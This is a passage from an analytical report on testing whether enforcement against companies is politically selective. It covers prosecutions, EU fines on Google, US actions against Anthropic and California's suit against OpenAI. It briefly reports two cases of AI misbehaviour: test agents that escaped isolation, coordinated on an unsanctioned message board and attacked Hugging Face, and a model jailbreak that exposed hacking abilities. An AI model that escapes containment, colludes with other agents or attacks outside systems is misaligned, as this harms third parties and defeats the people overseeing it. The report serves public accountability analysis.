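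This clever test suggests that sentences are a poor measure of how strong a case was when the prosecutor brought it, but there are still reasons for doubt. Among defendants charged before *Booker*, the gap narrowed by a similar amount after the decision, but the change was not statistically significant. The prosecutors' own recommendations also changed. After *Booker*, they appear to have recommended leniency about 12 percentage points less often for opponents than for allies. The explanation based on caution does not obviously predict this, because the decision gave judges more freedom but didn't make it any safer for a prosecutor to look soft on an ally.

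Conviction rates are also consistent with Gordon's view. Nyhan and Rehavi found no measurable difference between the parties' conviction rates near elections. Among all 489 defendants, however, courts convicted 90 per cent of allies and 82 per cent of opponents of at least one charge, as would be expected if the cases against opponents were weaker. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if every defendant were a separate case, but many were co-defendants, so the real figure is higher. Opponents also faced 51 per cent more counts on average but pleaded guilty to only 22 per cent more. The evidence on timing is therefore stronger than the evidence that cases against opponents were as sound as those against allies.

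The same problem would affect settlements with an AI regulator. A small fine for a critic might mean the case was weak, or that the regulator feared looking vindictive. An observer should record the penalty staff first proposed as well as the final one.

### Foreign companies and Argentine politicians

Regulators may also time cases against companies. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforce the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans companies from bribing foreign officials. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2020) compares the dates of 589 cases from 1985 to 2017 with the dates of Senate elections in the states where the companies had subsidiaries. Senate elections suit this comparison because their dates are fixed years ahead and differ between states.

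In the year before an election, the probability of enforcement against foreign companies rose by 20 per cent, with no similar rise for American companies. Foreign companies that competed with American ones were more likely to be targets, which fits Cohen and Li's explanation that politicians want to help local businesses before an election and enforcers respond. The pattern alone does not show how a senator's campaign would influence officials in Washington.

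The case used as an illustration is not very persuasive. The French oil company Total, which had subsidiaries in Texas, agreed on May 29, 2013 to pay $245.2 million over bribes in Iran. Texas held its Senate election more than 17 months later, on November 4, 2014, so the settlement came in "the year before" the election only in the sense of the previous calendar year. Large companies also have subsidiaries in many states, so almost any settlement will come before a Senate election in one of them. The statistical comparison with American companies is better evidence than any single case.

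Enforcement can also bunch before elections because people file more complaints then. *Witch Hunts?* (Feierherd, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Tuñón, 2023) examines corruption complaints against Argentine politicians in the federal courts of Buenos Aires from 2013 to 2021, a period with 11 national elections. The probability of at least one complaint against a politician on a given day was 26 per cent higher just before an election than just after it.

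The Argentine data do not fit well with the accusation, common among Latin American politicians, that governments use the courts to destroy the opposition. Before elections, complaints against the governing coalition rose by an estimated 20 per cent and complaints against the opposition by an estimated 15 per cent, and members of both coalitions filed more complaints. Neither rise is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the difference between them means little. Two leading newspapers also covered corruption more before elections, which gave politicians a good moment to file.

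Enforcement can cluster around an event simply because complaints do. An honest prosecutor in Argentina who opened every file on the day it arrived would be busy in October, because more complaints arrive around the elections. AI companies could produce the same effect by complaining about a rival's safety tests in the week of the rival's launch. An observer therefore needs the date of each complaint as well as the date of the regulator's response.

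### How many cases a timing test needs

The simplest version of the test needs only a table of four numbers. Suppose prosecutors in another country file these charges within six months of an election:

| | Before the election | After the election | Share before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| **Allies** | 15 | 20 | 43% |

The allies are the control group. If prosecutors had also filed 60 per cent of the allies' cases before the election, something that affects everyone, such as a deadline, would probably explain the timing. The gap here is 17 percentage points, slightly larger than the 15 points in the American data. But with only 85 cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.12). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4 to 38 points, so the data are compatible with a very large bias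 or with none.

The same percentages would become statistically significant at about 135 cases. An AI regulator is unlikely to take that many formal actions, so it's usually better to reconstruct the history of each important decision. The dates to compare will often be those of product launches, funding rounds or trade talks rather than elections.

### Delay as a decision

Two of the European Commission's cases against Google show how much an outsider can learn from a single delay. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, but it also negotiates trade agreements. The Parliament Magazine's *Blackmail or realpolitik?* calls this its "double hat".

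The first case concerned Google's advertising technology. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reports that the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, planned to announce a penalty on September 1, 2025, but the Commission suspended it a few hours beforehand, after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) gives the same date and reports that senior officials outside the competition team worried about the decision's timing and severity.

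Three people told Reuters that the Commission was holding back its adtech fine on Google until the United States cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5 to 15 per cent, as it had agreed to do (*Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties*, 2025). Crofts and colleagues also reported that a senior US Justice Department official had emailed Brussels to suggest a delay. She reportedly wanted to keep the antitrust case separate from the trade talks, so the email is not clear evidence of a threat.

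The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened to cancel the fine. Stieffatre, in *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*, quotes its answer that the investigation was "still ongoing" and that "no decision has been taken". A spokesperson added that commissioners decide such matters together and all have a say. The Commission also said that its cooperation with the United States does not influence such internal procedures. Part of this answer is compatible with the reports, because if every commissioner has a say, the trade commissioner could object to an antitrust fine through the normal procedure. And if the Commission suspended the decision in the morning, as reported, it had not yet taken it.

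On September 5 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' briefing *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*. The four-day delay can hardly have harmed Google's rivals, but it might have lasted longer without the bad publicity. One of Reuters' sources had expected a delay of up to a month, and Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, had called the postponement an alarming precedent. The public evidence does not show whether criticism shortened the delay.

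The second case was about the Digital Markets Act, and the reported delay was much longer. In spring 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had personally stopped a fine against Google planned for March. heise online's *Halt of Google fine?* reports that the European Parliament called on the Commission to conclude its cases without political considerations, and that 34 organisations sent von der Leyen an open letter. In the letter, which Check My Ads (2026) published, the organisations concede that nobody had confirmed the delay.

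The fine came on July 23, about four months after the reported date. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) divides it into €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’* cites reports of a larger planned fine, in the single-digit billions.

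Politics could explain the later date and the lower amount, but so could Google's behaviour. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports that the Commission praised "constructive" talks and that Google had started testing changes to its search results. A regulator may reasonably wait a few months if the company is fixing the problem. The leaked amount may also have been wrong.

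A comparison with similar cases is more useful than the leaks. The Commission opened its Digital Markets Act investigations of Google, Apple and Meta on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, after 13 months, but took 28 months to fine Google. Apple's case is a fairly close match for half of Google's, because both concerned restrictions on app developers. The extra 15 months need an explanation, and the Commission could provide one by publishing when Google made each offer and when its own staff finished their work.

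The date the Commission finally chose for the Google fine does not suggest that it was simply avoiding American anger. Existing US tariffs were expiring and Washington was preparing new ones (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). On the day of the fine, the US trade representative said the EU was creating uncertainty about the trade agreement (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). A day later, President Trump threatened tariffs and a trade investigation (AFP, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026). When journalists asked Ribera about American pressure, she said the Commission's duty was to make sure companies fully respect its laws.

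The European critics think the Commission went easy on Google, while the American government thinks the Commission singles out American companies. The delays are evidence only about the first claim. To test the second, an observer would have to compare Google's treatment with that of non-American companies.

How much politics should influence the choice of date is also debatable. MLex, the news service that broke the advertising story, says in a commentary that competition decisions often require "political finesse". Moving an announcement by two days to avoid a summit seems harmless if the Commission would do the same for any company. Holding back a finished decision until another government cuts its car tariffs is different, because those tariffs have nothing to do with whether Google broke the law. If the reports about September 2025 are right, the decision lacked political independence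 for those four days, even though the Commission eventually imposed the fine.

### Ordinary reasons for clustering

Before treating a cluster of cases as political, an observer should check for more ordinary explanations.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| **Budget year.** The US federal year ends on September 30, and an office may want to finish its cases by then. | Look at the same weeks in years without an election, and at cases with no political interest. |
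| **Legal deadlines.** A time limit may be about to expire. | Count the days left when the regulator acted. A case with two years to spare was not urgent for this reason. |
| **News and complaints.** A scandal may bring in many complaints at once. | Measure the time from each complaint to the regulator's response, and repeat the test without recent complaints. |
| **The company's own requests.** It may have asked for more time or offered to change its product. | Get the dates of these requests, and see whether other companies got as much time. |
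| **One large investigation.** It may lead to several charges on the same day. | Count the investigation once. Nyhan and Rehavi's 489 defendants came from only 286 cases. |

An ordinary cause may explain why a regulator was busy in October but not why it was busy only with opponents. The check should therefore always cover both groups.

An observer who checks enough dates is also likely to find a suspicious coincidence. Suppose an observer lists eight sensitive dates in a year, including elections, summits and model launches, and counts any action within two weeks before or after one as suspicious. If the periods don't overlap, they cover 32 of the year's 52 weeks, so an action on a random date would have a 62 per cent chance of being counted as suspicious. The observer should choose a few dates in advance and explain why each would matter to the company or the government.

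The best evidence is a record of when a case was ready. For each case, a regulator could log the dates when staff finished their work, when the leadership received the file, and when the announcement was made. An auditor could read the log in confidence while cases are still open. In the example of the two AI models, suppose staff finished both reviews within a week, and the director approved the friendly company's model the same day but kept the critic's file for another 12 weeks. The auditor would then know to ask the director, not the staff, about the delay.

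## Applying the tests to recent actions against technology companies

Four recent American cases show how these tests work on real decisions. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated a critic of Elon Musk's platform X, and California sued OpenAI. The same five questions apply to each:

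1. **Comparable target:** did the authority leave alone someone who had done much the same thing?
2. **Procedure:** did it follow its normal steps?
3. **Reason:** what explanation did officials give, and does it fit their other actions?
4. **Timing:** when did they act, and what else was happening then?
5. **Court:** what has a judge found?

The court's ruling on legality doesn't settle whether the action was biased. A judge can strike down an unbiased action because an official skipped a required step, or uphold a biased one because the law gives officials wide discretion. Even when the ruling is narrow, lawsuits are useful to an observer because they force governments to produce documents.

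### The Commerce Department and Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a private letter. The letter required a licence for any foreign person to use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

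The stated reason was a security flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the jailbreak gave access to serious hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. If those reports are accurate, the government had a good reason to act quickly. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so it is hard to guess which outcome it wanted.

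Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that the same method worked on an OpenAI model the government had left unrestricted. This is the company's best argument, but it does not settle whether enforcement was selective. A jailbreak gives an attacker whatever abilities the model has, so the same method can be far more dangerous on a more capable model. A comparable model would have the same flaw and about the same hacking ability. Government testers could check this by using the method on both models and comparing what each one then did.

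OpenAI also faced government pressure. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the company made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI and Anthropic both called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. The delays were also fairly similar. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on June 26 and had permission for a broad release by July 8, at most 12 days later, while Anthropic's ordinary customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

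The main difference is that the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, which OpenAI accepted, but sent Anthropic a legal order that made it withdraw products people were already using. The government could argue that OpenAI had shown it the models in advance, so no order was necessary. Kessler hinted at this when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the review process in the president's June executive order. But the executive order was only ten days old when Anthropic got its letter, and officials had not yet written the review framework. A company could hardly be at fault for not following it, although OpenAI's launch two weeks later shows that an informal preview was possible.

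The evidence on procedure is mixed. Kessler said that no interagency review took place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not necessarily review the private "is-informed" letters in which Commerce tells a company it needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) confirms that Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

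The restriction the letter imposed was much less normal. Mayer Brown points out that the same bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access. The firm calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world, on these legal grounds, "without precedent". Using a new legal theory first against a company that was already fighting the government is a warning sign, but a weak one, because the hacking abilities were also new and the first company to release a dangerous model will always be the first to face a new restriction.

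The timing fits both explanations. Restricting a model just after its launch does a lot of commercial damage, but that is also when outsiders start to find its flaws. The letter came 15 weeks after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a campaign against the company. To test that suspicion, an observer would need to know when Amazon reported the flaw and when the government's testers finished their work.

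The way the restriction ended is also ambiguous. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 because appropriate safeguards were in place, and on June 30 Commerce withdrew the restriction (S&P Global calls this a partial reversal). The withdrawal supports the government's account if Anthropic had fixed the flaw by then, but if little had changed, the flaw may never have justified such a drastic order.

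No court had ruled on the letter by the time of the withdrawal. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn it, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained more broadly that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone. Whatever the motive for this letter, he fairly described the problem facing anyone who tries to compare like cases.

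### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

The Pentagon case has a much better public record. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The dates below come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

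| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **January 9** | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". |
| **February 24** | Hegseth tells Anthropic to agree by 5 p.m. on February 27 or he will designate it a supply chain risk. As an alternative, he may use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude. |
| **February 26** | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses. |
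| **February 27, 3:47 p.m.** | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. |
| **About an hour later** | Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. |
| **March 2** | Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, signs a four-page memo giving the reasons. |
| **March 3** | Hegseth formally makes the designation. |
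| **March 4** | Michael emails Amodei that the two sides are "very close" to a deal. |

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on August 27. On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1.

#### The government's case

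Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas explained why an army has good reason to worry about software that may refuse an order. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

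Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument about contracts more generally. A company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. (Thayer filed a brief on the Pentagon's side.)

#### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic said that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each model first. The government did not dispute this. The government's main example, refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation.

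These answers deal well with the fear of sabotage but less well with the fear of refusal. A model that nobody can alter remotely may still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. Testing should catch many such refusals, but probably not all those that would arise in the confusion of a war.

The government's explanation also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. Such a change after a challenge is one sign of pretext, although officials who had misunderstood the technology might make the same correction honestly.

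#### Comparable targets

Whether Anthropic had a comparable rival depends on the basis of comparison. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if only the technology is compared, Anthropic's competitors were similar cases that the Pentagon did not act against. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. The government's concession weakens that point, because being a black box would be an equally good reason to exclude every AI company.

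Anthropic may have differed from other suppliers on contract terms, though. Hegseth told the company that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Comparing the two companies' contract drafts would show how much OpenAI conceded that Anthropic did not.

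The supply-chain risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is a very different target.

#### Procedure, reason and timing

The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, whose post was in research and engineering, wrote it instead while negotiating with the company. Although he said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation, the rules had not changed. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the formal determination only on March 19, 16 days after it was dated.

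The written reasons are the best evidence of motive in any of the four cases. In his memo, Michael argues that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew again when the company began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials seldom put such a motive in writing. But Michael also gives reasons unrelated to speech.

The timing is also suggestive. Trump posted 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, without waiting for a final answer, although Amodei had publicly refused the day before. The memo giving the reasons came three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael's email about being close to a deal is hard to reconcile with his view that the company was an unacceptable threat.

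#### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws use different definitions, which partly explains why the two courts disagreed. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this means covert acts, not an open contract dispute. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority thought this wider wording could cover Claude's built-in restrictions.

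Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

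The courts disagreed about retaliation, and the definitions do not explain why. Judge Lin found that the government had not shown it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

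Each court's explanation has some support. The two quiet years are weaker evidence than Judge Lin suggests, because Hegseth's order of January 9 changed what the Pentagon would accept. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety long before, without any such reaction. But if the appeals court's explanation is right, the memo's complaint about the press has no obvious purpose.

The courts were also judging actions of different scope. The appeals court considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Judge Lin also had to consider the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Fear of a failure in battle cannot easily explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his order to contractors. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*,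 by the law firm Wiley, reports that the government's lawyers said in court that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

An observer should also consider who appointed the judges. President Biden appointed Judge Lin, and President Trump appointed Judges Katsas and Rao (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The first President Bush appointed Judge Henderson, who sided with Anthropic, so the votes did not simply follow party lines.

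On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

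### The Federal Trade Commission and Media Matters

Media Matters is a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements for well-known brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several large advertisers left the platform, and X sued, accusing Media Matters of manipulating its feed to produce the pairings. In May 2025 the FTC ordered Media Matters to hand over a wide range of documents, including its communications with other watchdog groups and material from its litigation with X.

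The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers and advocacy groups had illegally colluded to boycott certain websites. This is a legitimate subject for a competition authority, because companies that agree among themselves not to deal with someone can break competition law. The authority does not need proof of an offence before it asks for documents. The FTC also had targets other than Media Matters. It approached other organisations that rate or monitor media, and in June 2025 it made the advertising company Omnicom promise, as a condition of a merger, not to steer advertising away from publishers on political grounds.

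But a longer list of targets does not rule out bias if all of them are on the same political side. A better comparison would be with a conservative group that had urged advertisers to leave a left-leaning outlet. If the FTC knew of such a campaign and saw similar signs of coordination between advertisers, but did not look into it, that would be evidence of selective enforcement.

The FTC issued its demand 18 months after the article, but only four months after Andrew Ferguson became the agency's chair in January 2025 and could first direct an investigation. The 18-month gap therefore does not by itself make the timing weak evidence of retaliation. By the time of the demand, the president had also dismissed the two Democratic commissioners.

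Media Matters sued, and on August 15, 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, a Biden appointee, temporarily blocked the demand. She found the demand was probably retaliation for the article. Her finding rested partly on hostile comments about Media Matters by people Ferguson later hired, and on his own public remarks, before he became chair, about the need to investigate progressives who fight "disinformation". In October the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. Another federal judge had already blocked a similar demand from the Republican attorney general of Texas.

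The ruling on the FTC's demand is preliminary, so it shows what the judge thought likely on early evidence. The remarks are also less direct evidence than the Pentagon's memo. They show that the people in charge disliked groups like Media Matters, but not that this dislike caused the demand. A neutral chair who also suspected collusion might have asked for some of the same documents, though probably not as many.

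In 2023, when a Democrat, Lina Khan, led the FTC, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made a similar accusation. They complained that the agency had sent Twitter (now X) more than 350 demands within a few months of Musk's takeover, including requests about journalists to whom he had given internal documents. The FTC replied that it was checking compliance with a privacy order that Twitter had accepted before Musk bought it, and a judge later refused to end that order or excuse Musk from testifying. The existing order gave the FTC a better reason to single out Twitter than it had for Media Matters, but the requests about journalists deserve the same suspicion as the demand for Media Matters' communications.

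### California's suit against OpenAI

A state brought the fourth action, so presidential control is not the concern here. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. California sued on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

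The state starts with a considerable advantage because nobody has to guess whether harm could occur. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". A company that tests hundreds of agents on breaking into computers should expect some of them to try to escape, and should design the test accordingly.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Companies run such tests to discover dangerous behaviour before the public is exposed to it, and heavy penalties for what they find could discourage them from testing or from letting outsiders investigate. Foreseeability may also be hard to prove, because OpenAI could have expected that an agent might escape without expecting hundreds of supposedly isolated agents to organise an attack together. The case will probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before July about the weaknesses of the test environment.

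A comparable target would be another developer whose agents attacked an outside company during a test. If there is none, the state has an obvious reason to sue OpenAI and not its rivals. Cases where criminals use a company's model to attack someone are less similar because a person chose the victim.

A public lawsuit is also an ordinary procedure for a state that believes a company broke the law. Unlike the recipient of a private letter, OpenAI can read the allegations and answer them before a judge decides on any penalty. The state's earlier dealings with the company do not suggest a vendetta either. In October 2025 California's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure after it made safety commitments.

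The filing date is mildly reassuring. The post of California attorney general was on the ballot on November 3, and the suit was filed 13 days later, too late to win anyone votes in that election. Nyhan and Rehavi found that federal prosecutors tended to charge political opponents before elections, when charges were most useful. But a politician can plan for a later election, and four months is also a normal time to prepare a complicated case.

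No court has assessed the claims yet. An early settlement would leave the main questions unanswered, since companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

### Comparing the four cases

The cases differ most in the kind of evidence available. In the Pentagon and FTC cases, officials commented on the target's speech or politics. For the Commerce Department, there is a possible like case but no comparable statement of motive. For California, a public incident explains the choice of target fairly well. With so few companies, counting the actions against each one would add little.

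| Case | What the evidence shows | What is only consistent with bias | What cannot be known without more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commerce and Anthropic** | Commerce used a new legal theory against one company, in a private letter and without interagency review. | The letter came soon after the Pentagon dispute, while a rival's model with reportedly the same flaw stayed available. | Whether the two models were equally dangerous, and what changed before the withdrawal. |
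| **Pentagon and Anthropic** | The Pentagon counted Anthropic's public criticism among its reasons. The order to contractors had no legal basis. | Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, and the Pentagon kept negotiating afterwards. | Whether the Pentagon would have excluded a company that refused the same terms quietly. |
| **FTC and Media Matters** | The agency's leaders had expressed hostility towards such groups, and its demand was very broad. | The demand came four months after a new chair took over. | Whether the FTC would have investigated a similar campaign by conservatives. |
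| **California and OpenAI** | A serious incident happened, and the state used a public procedure. | Very little so far, beyond the fact that an elected official can benefit from suing a large company. | Whether the state would have sued another developer over the same conduct. |

Selective enforcement by the Commerce Department is possible but not proven. The government had a plausible security reason for its action, and OpenAI faced a delay of similar length. Publishing the test results for both companies' models would do more to settle the question than further argument about motives.

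The evidence against the Pentagon is much stronger, but not equally strong for every action the government took. The ban across all agencies and the order to contractors look like punishment for a public dispute, because they went far beyond the military risk that officials described. The narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems is harder to judge, because a buyer may refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes. An impartial official could have reached that decision, though probably not by this procedure. The appeals court's ruling makes the exclusion lawful for now, but the memo's complaint about the press is still evidence that it was meant as punishment.

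Retaliation is also the more likely explanation for the FTC's demand to Media Matters. This conclusion is less certain than the one about the Pentagon's wider bans, because the judge ruled at an early stage and the evidence of motive is less direct.

There is currently no good evidence that California singled out OpenAI for political reasons. That judgement would change if another developer had a similar incident and the state did nothing, or if the state's internal messages showed that officials decided to target OpenAI before they knew what had happened.

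## How AI oversight bodies and proposals score

None of these four actions came from a body whose main job is to oversee AI. A few such bodies exist, and politicians and company leaders proposed several more in 2026. Most of them have made few or no public decisions, so the best evidence about their independence is usually the law or draft that sets them up.

### A sheet of ten items

Six of the ten items below concern political independence: who appoints the body's leaders, how long they serve, who can remove them, whether they can serve again, who sets the budget and who can overrule its decisions. Each gets 1 if the rule protects the body, ½ if it does so partly and 0 if it leaves the matter to the government or institution that the body belongs to.

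Where the law has no rule, the sheet records "silent" instead of a mark. The total is then a range, with every silence counted as 0 at the lower end and as 1 at the upper end.

The other four items get notes but no marks. The share of money from industry belongs on a separate scale, for industry independence. Access to models and the ability to publish findings are powers, which the sheet keeps apart from independence. The duty to give reasons is a form of accountability. (Access is a borderline case, since a body with a legal right to test a model has less need to please its developer.)

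| | EU AI Office | Ireland's AI Office (Bill of June 2026) | UK and US testing institutes | California's private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints?** | European Commission (0) | Minister, later from recommended candidates (½) | Parent department (0) | Developer hires, state approves |
| **Term** | Silent | Fixed, but the law sets only a maximum (½) | Silent | Silent |
| **Removal** | Silent | For listed causes, some of them broad (½) | Silent | State can end approval |
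| **Reappointment** | Silent | Allowed, with a cap on total years (½) | Silent | Silent |
| **Who sets the budget?** | Commission, within the EU budget (0) | Minister, from money parliament votes (0) | Parent department (0) | Developer pays a fee |
| **Who can overrule?** | Commission (0) | Minister, on some policy matters (½) | Parent department (0) | Developer may not control conclusions |
| **Political independence, out of 6** | **0 to 3** | **2½** | **0 to 3** | **No total** |
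| **Industry money** | No levy | None planned | Public money | Possibly all of it |
| **Guaranteed model access** | Yes, for general-purpose models | No, other authorities have it | No, voluntary | No |
| **Power to publish** | Silent on test results | Annual report | Silent | Reports methods to the state, findings to the developer |
| **Duty to give reasons** | Yes, for binding decisions | Minister must explain removing the chief executive | Silent | Must justify redactions |

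California's verifiers have no total because the marks assume that a government does the appointing and paying.

The realistic score for the EU, British and American bodies is near the bottom of their 0 to 3 ranges, so the ranges do not mean that these bodies might be more independent than Ireland's. Their rules do not cover terms of office or removal because their heads are ordinary officials. Civil service rules usually protect an official's job and pay, but not the right to stay in a particular post.

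Ireland's score of 2½ also depends on judgement. A minister could claim full marks for the removal rule because it lists the permitted causes, while a critic could give it 0 because one of those causes, that removal is necessary for effective governance, might cover almost anything. The total would be 3 on the minister's reading and 2 on the critic's.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the job of supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. It has more than 125 staff, though many of them work on policy or research, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study by the think tank interface of how countries are applying the Act.

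But the Office is a unit of one of the European Commission's departments. The powers legally belong to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the Office. If staff wanted to fine a developer, the commissioners could decline without overruling anyone, because the decision is theirs.

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it has no matching clause for the AI Office. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some protection from those governments. It has much less protection from the Commission's other interests, including trade concerns, which reportedly delayed a fine against Google in 2025.

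This design is defensible. The Commission already enforces competition law the same way, and EU case law limits how much discretion it can hand to a separate agency, so a fully independent AI regulator would have been legally harder to create.

### Ireland: a separate office with the minister's money

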